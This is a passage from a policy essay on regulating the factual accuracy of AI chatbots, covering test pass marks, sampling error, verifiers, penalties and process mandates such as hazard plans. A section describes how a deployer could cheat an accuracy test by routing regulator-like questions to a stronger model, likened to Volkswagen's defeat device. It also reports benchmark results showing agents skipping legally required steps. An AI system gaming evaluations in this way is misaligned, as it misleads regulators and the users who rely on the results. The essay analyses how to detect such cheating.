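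The minimum share of answers prevents this, but setting it too high brings back guessing. Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model abstains when two attempts disagree, and Gemini 3 Pro then answered only about 70 percent of the questions. A minimum of 85 percent would have ruled that remedy out. The questions were hard and the model had to rely on memory, so a chatbot that can look up the city's rules should answer a higher share. The regulator can find a realistic figure by testing several careful products before it writes the clause.

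A reply such as "please see our website" should count as a refusal. The test should also include some questions that the rules do not settle, such as one about a benefit that does not exist. The chatbot should decline these, so they do not count towards the minimum.

### Choosing the pass mark

Suppose the laboratory grades 1,000 answers. Allowing 20 errors seems natural, since that is 2 percent of 1,000. But chance affects how many errors turn up in a sample. If a model's true error rate is p, the probability that it makes no more than c errors in n answers is

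Σ (n choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for every k from 0 to c

The table uses this formula to show how often models of different quality would pass three tests.

| True error rate | Up to 20 errors in 1,000 | Up to 12 errors in 1,000 | Up to 82 errors in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 79% | over 99% |
| 1.5% | 92% | 27% | 81% |
| 2% | 56% | 4% | 4% |
| 2.5% | 18% | under 1% | under 1% |

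With 20 errors allowed, a model exactly at the 2 percent limit passes more than half the time, and one with a true error rate of 2.5 percent passes nearly one time in five. Allowing only 12 errors makes those passes rare, but it also fails about one in five models whose true rate is 1 percent, half the limit. To pass 19 times out of 20, a model would need a true rate of about 0.8 percent. In practice, this standard is much stricter than the 2 percent limit, which a legislator may not have intended.

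With a sample of 5,000 answers, far fewer good models would fail. A model with a true error rate of about 1.4 percent would pass 19 times out of 20. To save money, the laboratory could test in two stages. It would pass any model with 12 or fewer errors in the first 1,000 answers. For each remaining model, it would grade another 4,000 answers and allow up to 82 errors across all 5,000. A model with a 1 percent error rate would almost always pass, after an average of about 1,800 graded answers. A model exactly at the limit would pass at most 7 or 8 percent of the time.

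Repeated attempts undo this protection. A model with a 4 percent chance of passing each test has about a one-in-three chance of passing at least one of ten (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.34). The rule should therefore require a company to explain what it has changed before retesting, and the regulator should publish every attempt.

These figures apply only if the laboratory has corrected for its grader's mistakes and each answer is a separate piece of evidence. The laboratory learns little more from ten rewordings of one question about housing benefit than from a single version.

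### Tests that a company cannot recognise

US law limits the pollution from a car's exhaust and lets the carmaker choose how to meet the limit. Regulators used to check new cars mainly in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software apparently detected the laboratory equipment, and the company's diesel cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed from the legal limit, as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* recounts. Volkswagen evaded the limit for seven years, and regulators found out only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

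A chatbot's deployer could cheat in much the same way. It could send any question that resembled the regulator's to a more expensive model, or let the model reason for longer before answering. The law should forbid this, but US law already forbade such "defeat devices" in cars, and it took road tests to expose Volkswagen. The regulator can do the equivalent for a chatbot by asking questions through ordinary customer accounts, in residents' own wording, over several weeks. It can also inspect a random sample of the deployer's records and compare the model and reasoning time used for test answers with those used for other answers.

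Even honest companies design their products to pass the required test. US regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and manufacturers produced air bags that protected people of that size. Those air bags killed children and smaller adults in the front seat in otherwise minor crashes. Regulators now require tests with dummies of several sizes. A test of an AI's answers about benefits would have a similar gap if lawyers wrote all the questions, because residents leave out details, misspell the names of benefits and ask two things at once.

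The questions stay secret only until the laboratory types them into the chatbot, because the city then has a copy in its records and can train on it. If the laboratory uses each question only once, it can publish the questions and answers afterwards so that the city can contest the grading. Quarterly tests of 1,000 questions would then need 4,000 new ones a year. Software can write many of these by varying the household's size, income and rent, and can work out each correct answer from the official formula. The city might train its chatbot on the pattern, which is acceptable because the regulator wants a chatbot that can calculate the right benefit for any household.

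### Retesting after updates

A chatbot can change suddenly when a developer releases a new model or the city edits its instructions. Repeating the full test after every edit would be slow and expensive. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) suggest separating what a company can monitor continuously from what needs periodic testing, and naming in advance the changes that need a formal reassessment.

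In the city's case, a new model would require the full test. A new benefit rate would require only a few dozen questions about that benefit, to confirm that the chatbot uses the new figure. The quarterly test would catch changes that nobody reported.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the European Union's AI Act, has a vaguer trigger. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties for such systems begin is generally exempt until the provider makes a "significant change" to its design. A regulator writing a rule for language models should state that replacing the underlying model counts as such a change.

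Frequent testing makes a fair pass mark more important. If each test allows 12 errors in 1,000, a model with a true error rate of 1 percent has about a 69 percent chance of failing at least one of five tests in a year. The two-stage test almost removes this problem.

### Who does the testing

Companies know their products best but have a reason to grade them generously. Regulators have less reason to do so but often lack the staff to do the grading. Private verifiers could do it instead, although New Zealand's experience with private building certifiers is discouraging.

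New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with broad objectives and let builders choose their methods. A builder could have the work certified by the local authority or by a private firm, whose certificate the authority had to accept. Many builders adopted cheap new kinds of cladding that let in water. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) reports estimates of up to 18,000 affected homes, and later estimates reached almost 90,000 buildings.

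May describes several simultaneous failures. The code had no objective for the shelter a building should provide and gave little detail about keeping out moisture. Neither local authorities nor private certifiers could judge the new cladding, and the law did not require inspections during construction. Developers could build where officials were lenient and then choose between a public and a private certifier, which produced a race to the bottom. A national authority was supposed to approve the private certifiers, but investigators found that many certifiers were poorly trained. Even so, both official inquiries supported keeping the outcome-based approach and blamed the lack of accountability around it.

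Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, propose a more ambitious use of private firms in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods of oversight. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't match the industry's expertise or speed, whereas private regulators could attract investment and specialist staff. They recognise that companies might prefer a lenient regulator, so the government would have to monitor regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that fell short.

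New Zealand's certifiers needed official approval too, so a licence is not enough. The government must also be able to tell a good verifier from a bad one. It can do this for the benefits chatbot by repeating a tenth of each laboratory's tests and comparing the results. This would be much harder with a verifier that judged whether a general-purpose model was "reliable", because the government would have no agreed result to compare.

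How verifiers are chosen and paid also matters. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could copy all three changes by assigning laboratories at random, paying them a fixed fee from a levy on deployers and repeating some of their tests.

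### Errors that come from a supplier

A deployer that fails a test may blame the developer, and a US meat company once won in court with a similar argument. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) limited *Salmonella* in ground beef. Inspectors took 53 samples, and a plant failed if more than five tested positive. The USDA gave plants the benefit of the doubt, since by the formula above, a plant with a true contamination rate of 7.5 percent, the official standard, would pass about 80 percent of the time.

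Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat from other suppliers, failed three rounds. In the first, 47 percent of its samples were positive. The USDA moved to withdraw its inspectors, without whom the plant could not operate, and the company sued.

In *Supreme Beef v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. The law let the USDA act against meat from plants with insanitary conditions, but the *Salmonella* could have already been in the meat Supreme Beef bought, so a positive sample did not prove that the plant was insanitary. The court also accepted that ordinary cooking kills *Salmonella*, so its presence alone did not make raw beef unlawful. The USDA kept testing, but it could no longer close a plant merely for failing the test.

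The ruling depended on the wording of one statute, and a legislature can avoid the problem by stating that a deployer is responsible for its product's errors wherever they originated. That is reasonable if the deployer can prevent or reduce those errors. A company that grinds meat can change suppliers or test the meat it buys. The city can likewise compare several models, have its chatbot quote the official rules, or stop using it for subjects it handles badly. A small pharmacy has less bargaining power with a developer, but it can still choose another product.

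The laboratory can also help find the cause. It could put the failed questions directly to the developer's model, along with the correct passage from the rules. If the model answers correctly, the city probably failed to find or supply the passage. If it still answers incorrectly, the model is more likely to be at fault.

A deployer needs information from its supplier to fix problems. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will give. If another company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and allow technical access for testing, unless it clearly stated in advance that nobody may make such a change.

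### Penalties

A regulator needs stronger evidence to fine a company than to withhold approval. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese 2017) includes the burden of proof among the choices that make outcome standards differ in practice. Under the 12-error pass mark, the company has to show that its error rate is below 2 percent. For a fine, the regulator should have to show that the rate is above 2 percent. It could set the threshold for a fine at 29 errors in a sample of 1,000, which a model exactly at the limit would reach only about 3 percent of the time. If a model made 13 to 28 errors, the regulator could order more tests or repairs.

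This protects companies from bad luck, but it also spares some that deserve a fine. A model with a true error rate of 3 percent would make 29 or more errors only about 60 percent of the time, though repeated tests would eventually catch it.

Fines for cheating should be much larger than fines for honest failure, because regulators rarely discover cheating. If a company saves $10 million by cheating and regulators catch one cheating company in ten, a fine of less than $100 million still leaves cheating profitable on average. Very large fines for honest failure would be a mistake, because deployers would refuse more questions or close useful services.

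A fine that applies only above the limit also gives a company little reason to improve once its product meets the limit. Publishing each product's error rate could help, at least where customers can choose between products. With a benefits chatbot, the city can choose another supplier, even though its residents can't choose another city's chatbot.

### Small tests backed by quality checks

Some answers are so expensive to grade that a test of 1,000 is impractical. The rules for US clinical laboratories offer a model for these cases. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, a laboratory that does more than the simplest tests must regularly analyse samples whose contents it does not know. For most substances, it receives five samples three times a year and must get at least four right each time, or all five for blood groups. If it fails two rounds out of three, it can lose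 the right to perform that test.

Five samples give little information about a laboratory's error rate. A laboratory that is wrong one time in five, an alarming rate, still passes a round about 74 percent of the time and has only about a 17 percent chance of failing at least two rounds in a year. The law therefore also requires qualified staff, routine equipment checks, records and regular inspections. Testing samples can expose a very bad laboratory, and the other requirements are meant to keep other laboratories reliable between rounds.

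The rules also address gaming. A laboratory must handle the test samples as it handles its patients' samples, and it can lose its certificate for sending them to another laboratory for analysis. A rule for AI could similarly forbid a deployer from passing test questions to a better model than the one its customers use.

For a hospital tool whose answers only specialists can grade, a few dozen blind cases each quarter would be affordable. That would be enough to detect that the tool had become much worse after an update, but too few to show that its error rate was below 1 percent.

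### Correct results without the required steps

AI systems increasingly act for their users as well as answering questions, and an action can succeed even though the system skipped something the law requires. Suppose a customer phones a bank to dispute a payment. If the bank wants the complaint confirmed in writing, US rules require it to tell the customer so and give an address. An AI agent that files the dispute without mentioning this has achieved the right result, but the customer doesn't know to send written confirmation.

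*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. AI agents handle 120 requests in areas such as banking, insurance and government benefits, using software tools and talking to a simulated customer. One check is whether the agent achieved the requested result. Another is whether it followed the required steps, such as giving notices, obtaining consent and avoiding unsupported promises.

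Seven models made a total of 840 attempts. They reached the right result in 69.3 percent of attempts, but only 13.8 percent of all attempts also passed the check on steps. About four out of five correct results therefore involved at least one procedural failure. For government benefits, the models reached the right result in 84.3 percent of attempts and passed both checks in 4.3 percent.

Those figures probably make the agents look worse than a court would. A single failed item, however minor, failed the whole attempt, and in 329 of the 466 cases where a correct result failed on procedure, the failure rested on an AI grader's judgment alone. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the researchers turned the law into checks. The grader agreed with a human expert 88 percent of the time on 120 attempts by one model, but the researchers had used those same attempts to refine the grader.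 Some of the models were also fairly old, such as GPT-4o mini. Still, the gap is so wide that a more lenient grader probably wouldn't close it.

The choice of checks can also change how models rank. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 achieved the right result equally often, so a regulator that tested only results would have rated them equal. But GLM-5.1 passed both checks 21.7 percent of the time, and DeepSeek only 13.3 percent.

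An outcome standard can cover some of the missing steps by counting what the customer was told as part of the result. It would then count as an error if the city's chatbot stated the right benefit but left out the deadline. A process mandate is still needed for other steps, such as asking for consent before submitting a claim, that protect the customer even when the final claim is correct.

### China's change from true content to better content

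China proposed an outcome standard for truth but replaced it with a process mandate before the rules took effect. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules requiring content from generative AI to be true and accurate. Read literally, the draft made every factual error a violation, which no provider could have avoided. The final version, which took effect that August, instead requires providers to take effective measures to make their content more accurate and reliable.

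In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that again set numerical thresholds. A provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them and show that at least 90 percent of the answers are acceptable. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

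Most of the risks in the document concern politics, discrimination and other content that the authorities consider harmful. Inaccuracy matters mainly for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. A 90 percent pass rate across these risks therefore does not limit factual errors to 10 percent.

The pass mark also makes no allowance for chance. A service whose true rate of unacceptable answers is exactly 10 percent will pass a 1,000-question test about 53 percent of the time. The document does, however, limit excessive refusals by requiring a separate sample of at least 300 questions that a model ought to answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 percent. Other governments could adopt that rule for quite different purposes.

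### The EU's "appropriate" accuracy

The EU's AI Act contains a duty that looks like an outcome standard. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout its life, and its instructions must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The law sets no number, and the European Commission's *Recital 74* says the level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

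The article covers only high-risk systems, which include both safety components of certain regulated products and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring. An AI system that helps a public authority decide who receives benefits is high-risk, but a chatbot that only explains the benefit rules probably isn't.

Technical standards were supposed to supply the missing detail. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one cited in the EU's Official Journal. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. They missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) extended it to 31 August, and they missed that deadline too.

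In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional shortcut. If national members respond favourably to a draft during consultation, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest were still under development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

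The standard on accuracy is among those still unfinished. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as a separate draft, prEN 18229-4, which is not specific to any sector. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under EU product safety law. The EU said it postponed them because standards were late and countries were slow to set up national authorities. The postponement covers Article 15 and the supplier duties in Article 25.

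Even a finished standard may contain no limit on errors. The Commission asked for specifications that require providers to choose, declare and reliably measure their own accuracy metrics. It wanted measurements against defined levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified". Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard cannot set useful limits, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation may be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would use the general standard for test methods and set the limits in separate profiles for each sector. They would also require confidence intervals, to show how much chance could have affected a reported error rate.

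Without such profiles, Article 15 will work mostly as a disclosure duty. A provider would choose a metric, measure its system and report the result. Authorities could still check whether the figure was true and argue that a very poor one was not "appropriate". New Zealand's building code shows the danger of relying on that argument, because its broad objectives left officials unable to say whether the new cladding was good enough.

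### Holding a company to its own figure

Texas has already challenged an AI company's accuracy claim without an AI accuracy law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which is the same number.

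The state's attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged they might have broken the Texas law against deceptive trade practices. That law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) explains. The case ended in September 2024 with an agreement. Pieces told Healthcare Dive that the agreement was not a financial settlement. The company denies wrongdoing and maintains its error rate is accurate.

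The agreement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its accuracy metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement runs for five years, but Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can end it after one year on request.

An auditor would find the advertised rate very hard to confirm. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. If the rate refers to individual statements instead of whole summaries, checking it would take less work, but the claim would be much weaker. A hospital can't judge the figure without knowing whether it refers to statements or summaries, and who decided which errors were severe.

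This kind of enforcement needs no new limit or agency, and it discourages companies from inventing impressive numbers. It can also discourage them from publishing any number, because the attorney general can't challenge an error rate that a company never advertised. Article 15 would address this problem for high-risk systems by requiring companies to declare their systems' accuracy.

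## Writing and auditing a process mandate

When counting errors is too expensive, a regulator can require companies to take steps that should prevent or catch them. The simplest version is a prescriptive rule, which names the step. For factual errors, the obvious steps are warning the reader, citing a source or having a person review the answer.

### Human review

US hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding must help patients who speak little English. They may use machine translation, but the federal rule, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review the translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to services, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule was in force in July 2026.

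This rule spares the government from measuring translation errors in dozens of languages. Quality has varied widely by language. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira et al., 2021) found that Google Translate kept the overall meaning of hospital discharge instructions 94 percent of the time in Spanish but only 55 percent in Armenian. Machine translation has improved since, but a hospital with no Armenian speaker still can't tell whether an Armenian translation is accurate.

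The wording of such a duty matters. Slator, a translation trade publication, reported that an earlier version required the translator to review the text for accuracy and edit it as needed. The current clause requires only review, although a separate clause says that language services must be accurate. The timing is also loose. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* says the US health department expects the review "as soon as practicable", which might be after the patient has taken the leaflet home.

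Another gap is that the review duty may not cover a chatbot that writes its answers directly in Spanish, because without an English original it has arguably not translated anything. If the duty does apply, no translator can review thousands of live conversations. Human review suits texts that a hospital writes once and uses many times, such as discharge instructions.

Reviewers also miss many errors. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 doctors to check AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. At that rate, if 3 percent of drafts were wrong, 2 percent of messages would still be wrong after review, even though the hospital's records would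 show that a doctor had reviewed every one.

A better rule would regulate how people review. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people followed fewer wrong AI suggestions when the design forced them to think first, for example by having them make their own decision before seeing the AI's. People also liked these designs least, so companies are unlikely to adopt them voluntarily. A rule could require such designs for the riskiest answers, cap the number of answers that one person reviews in an hour, and have the company test its reviewers with planted errors.

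### Warnings and citations

Warnings take almost no effort to add, yet developers have been dropping them. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found a medical disclaimer in 26 percent of language models' answers to health questions in 2022 and in about 1 percent in 2025. A legal duty would bring the disclaimers back, but they might not help much.

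A warning is useful if it makes people doubt the wrong answers more than the right ones. A permanent line such as "AI can make mistakes" appears with right and wrong answers alike. Bo, Wan and Anderson (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2024) tested a general disclaimer and two other ways to discourage overreliance on a model. People relied on the model less, but they generally did not get better at telling when to rely on it.

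Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. Such warnings only help if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong, and Sadi and colleagues found that about three-quarters of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt.

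People also learn to ignore warnings when they see too many. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts.

California requires health providers to label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The doctors in Biro's study missed many errors, so some reviewed messages may need the label too.

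Citations let readers check an answer, but few do. When the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, people who saw a Google AI summary clicked one of its sources in about 1 percent of visits. The source may also fail to support the answer, as Oumi often found in its study of these summaries. A rule that only requires citations would not prevent this.

A duty to quote is stronger. If a chatbot must show the sentence that supports its answer, software can confirm that the sentence appears word for word in the source, and the reader can compare it with the answer without leaving the page. The quoted sentence may still be about the wrong benefit or the wrong patient. A management-based rule is meant to make someone work out how that could happen in each system.

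### A hazard plan for a chatbot that searches documents

The food safety system HACCP, under which each processor finds and controls its own hazards, is a practical template for a process mandate. Coglianese and Lazer explain that the processor works from a flow chart of production. It must decide in advance how often to take readings at each control point and what to do when a reading is outside the limit.

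For the city chatbot that answers residents' questions about benefits, the flow chart would begin when staff add an official document to the collection. Software then divides the document into passages. When a resident asks a question, a search system picks the passages that seem relevant, and the model writes an answer from them. The table shows part of a plan, with illustrative limits.

| Stage | Hazard | Limit | Check | Correction |
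|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff add documents | A page gives last year's rate | No page may show an old rate once a new one takes effect | Software compares every page with the official table each night | Remove the page and find out why nobody updated it |
| Resident asks | The question omits household size, which the amount depends on | The chatbot must ask before it gives an amount | Staff read 100 conversations a week | Change the instructions and retest |
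| Search picks passages | The passages describe a similar benefit | The right passage is among the results for 98 percent of test questions | Staff run 300 test questions each week and after every change | Restore the previous version |
| Model writes answer | The answer contains an amount or date that the passages do not | Every amount and date must appear in a passage | Software checks each answer before the resident sees it | Block the answer and pass the question to staff |

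The analysis is worth doing because the main cause of error may be somewhere unexpected. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 96 percent of questions. With the right passage, the model gives a wrong answer 1 percent of the time. Without it, the model guesses and is wrong 70 percent of the time. The overall error rate is

0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.70 = 0.0096 + 0.028 = 3.8 percent

Almost three-quarters of the errors come from the 4 percent of questions for which the search failed. If the city bought a better model that made half as many errors when the search found the right passage, the overall error rate would fall only to 3.3 percent. If it instead improved the search to find the right passage for 99 percent of questions, the rate would fall to 1.7 percent.

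When a fault occurs, HACCP requires the firm to find and remove the cause, confirm that the process is back under control, prevent a recurrence, and keep affected food off the market. The city's equivalent of keeping food off the market would be to stop the chatbot from answering questions about a benefit until staff had fixed the page about that benefit.

The analogy with food is weakest when it comes to setting limits. A meat processor can look up the temperature that kills *Salmonella*, but the city has no comparable research showing that a search score of 98 percent will keep wrong answers below any particular level. The rule should therefore require the company to grade a sample of final answers and check that errors do become rarer when the system stays within its limits.

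A regulator also has to decide how detailed a process mandate should be. The Massachusetts rule on toxic chemicals requires firms to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that a plant's operating instructions must cover, from start-up to emergency shutdown. Coglianese and Lazer warn that vague criteria leave inspectors to judge arbitrarily, while very detailed ones remove the flexibility that justified using a process mandate.

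One compromise is to pair a general rule with detailed, non-binding guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for juice and fish. A processor that departs from the guidance must show scientifically that its own method is adequate. An AI regulator could likewise publish a model plan for chatbots that search documents. A small town could copy the plan, and a company with a better method could use its own if test results supported it. The risk is that inspectors come to treat the guidance as law.

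### Whether to require planning, action or both

A government can require a company to make a plan, to carry it out, or both. Coglianese and Lazer base the choice on what the company would do anyway. Let C be the cost of planning, M the company's gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and E(M) the value of M it expects before planning. Without a rule, a company will plan only if E(M) is greater than C, and carry out the plan only if M turns out to be positive.

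| Does planning seem worth its cost to the company? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government should require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

The city's outdated pages may belong in the second row. Nobody has looked for them because looking takes staff time, but once someone finds a page with last year's rate, correcting it takes little work and reduces complaints, so a duty to look would be enough. This is also the easiest case for the regulator to supervise, because it can check that the city put trained people on the task and studied the causes of error, without judging the plan in detail.

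The third row contains a trap. Suppose that planning has a 10 percent chance of finding a change that saves the company $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, and the company will do it if it costs less. Now suppose that the government makes companies carry out whatever they find, and that there is also a 10 percent chance of finding a change that benefits only the public and costs the company $2 million. Planning is now worth

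0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

and the company is better off not looking. If it has already looked, it has a reason to hide the result. A duty to act therefore needs at least some rules that make the planning visible.

Coglianese and Lazer think the last row is the most common. They put food safety there because it is hard to trace an illness back to one plant, so the plant doesn't bear the full cost of its mistakes. Most harmful factual errors probably belong there too. A tenant who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's answer may never learn that the answer was wrong, and the company that supplied the chatbot won't hear about the error. The regulator's job is hardest in this row because it must be able to judge both the plan and what the company does with it.

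### Approving and inspecting plans

Canada approves fish processors' plans before they take effect, while the United States reviews them when an inspector visits. Early approval helps where the criteria are unclear or where firms might treat planning as a formality, but it takes a lot of staff. A regulator could not approve every change to thousands of chatbots, but it could require approval for a few dangerous uses, such as drug dosing, and have other deployers keep their plans on file.

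Inspections have been a weak point of HACCP. Coglianese and Lazer report that the FDA could visit each fish processor only once a year and examined a single product line. In about half of the visits, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. The USDA had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

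An AI regulator has an advantage over these agencies because it can question a chatbot on any day without travelling, and it can check the system's logs to see which passages the search returned and what the model wrote. Its staff would still need to understand search systems and language models well enough to notice what a plan had left out.

Private auditors could supply some of that expertise, though, like private testers, they might be too lenient. Insurers could also supply it. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe a proposal for compulsory insurance combined with inspections by the insurer, which has a reason to be strict because it pays the claims. An insurer has less reason to be strict about AI errors, because it pays nothing to people who never discover why they were harmed.

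### What management-based rules have achieved

Many firms followed HACCP badly in its first years. Three years after the rule for fish took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply. The USDA's in-depth reviews of 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations at 44, and 42 had not completed their hazard analysis, on which the rest of the plan depends. The reviews covered less than 1 percent of plants, so the exact share is not a reliable estimate for all plants.

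Food nevertheless became safer. *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, and Coglianese and Lazer point out that other causes may have contributed. The USDA also introduced limits on *Salmonella* at the same time as the duty to plan, so we can't tell from these figures which had more effect.

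Evidence from the chemical industry is even weaker. Claims for damage fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but the workplace rule on chemical hazards dates from 1992, halfway through the period.

Massachusetts provides a purer test because its law requires only planning. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the law to a group of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn, which residents blamed on toxic waste. When campaigners seemed likely to win a ban on many chemicals, industry negotiated a planning law instead. Since 1989, firms have had to study how they use toxic chemicals and write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner must certify, but they don't have to carry out the plan.

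In one survey, about 80 percent of firms said they had carried out at least some of what they planned. The state reported that firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41 percent between 1990 and 1999 and that toxic emissions fell by 87 percent. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, including some without such a law.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, dealt with this problem by using data on just over 31,000 plants across the country to compare those that had to plan with those that did not. Fourteen states had adopted laws requiring plants to plan in the 1990s. The plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. According to Coglianese and Nash, an early version of the research put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals. That figure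 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the plants released to begin with.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found that a wider group of state programmes, which also included technical advice, grants and awards, cut an average plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 percent. Filing fees, and penalties for failing to report, changed only the releases of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Advice also spread between plants in the same industry, even across state lines. An AI regulator should therefore check companies' reports against its own samples and publish the hazards that companies find so that others can look for them.

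Coglianese and Nash doubt that the gains are large or dependable enough to make such methods the main way to protect the environment. Of the four studies they discuss, Bennear's was the most favourable. Another surveyed factories that had adopted environmental management systems because their customers required it. Managers of these factories reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills than managers of factories without such systems, but no significant difference in air or water pollution. In a voluntary programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements came before the programme began. In a campaign to clean up Boston's Charles River, inspections and enforcement were responsible for much of the improvement.

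They also report the view that the biggest improvements need large investments, which firms rarely make just because they have written a plan. If planning reduced factual errors by the same 11 to 15 percent as toxic releases, a chatbot's error rate would fall from 4 percent to about 3.5 percent. Fan and colleagues found that web search halved one model's unsupported claims. If the regulator already knows of a remedy that effective, it should require it and use the plan to find the errors that remain.

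### Credit reports and "reasonable procedures"

The longest-running American process mandate for factual accuracy applies to credit reports. Credit bureaus collect records of people's debts from banks and other lenders, and sell reports that lenders, landlords and employers use in screening applicants. Like an AI developer, a bureau makes a vast number of factual statements without checking each one.

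The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", but it does not limit how many of their statements may be wrong. Courts have generally held that a bureau with reasonable procedures is not liable for the errors that still occur. They have decided what is reasonable by comparing the harm an error could do with the cost of preventing it.

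More than 40 years later, the Federal Trade Commission published the first large study of the results. For the study, which the agency reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports from the three national bureaus with expert help and disputed anything that seemed wrong and important.

| Of 1,001 consumers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one item | 262 | 26% |
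| Had a report changed as a result | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category, which could mean cheaper loans | 52 | 5% |

About one person in five had an error that a bureau corrected, and about one in twenty had an error serious enough to affect what they paid to borrow. The share of entries that were wrong would be far lower, because each person had three reports containing many entries.

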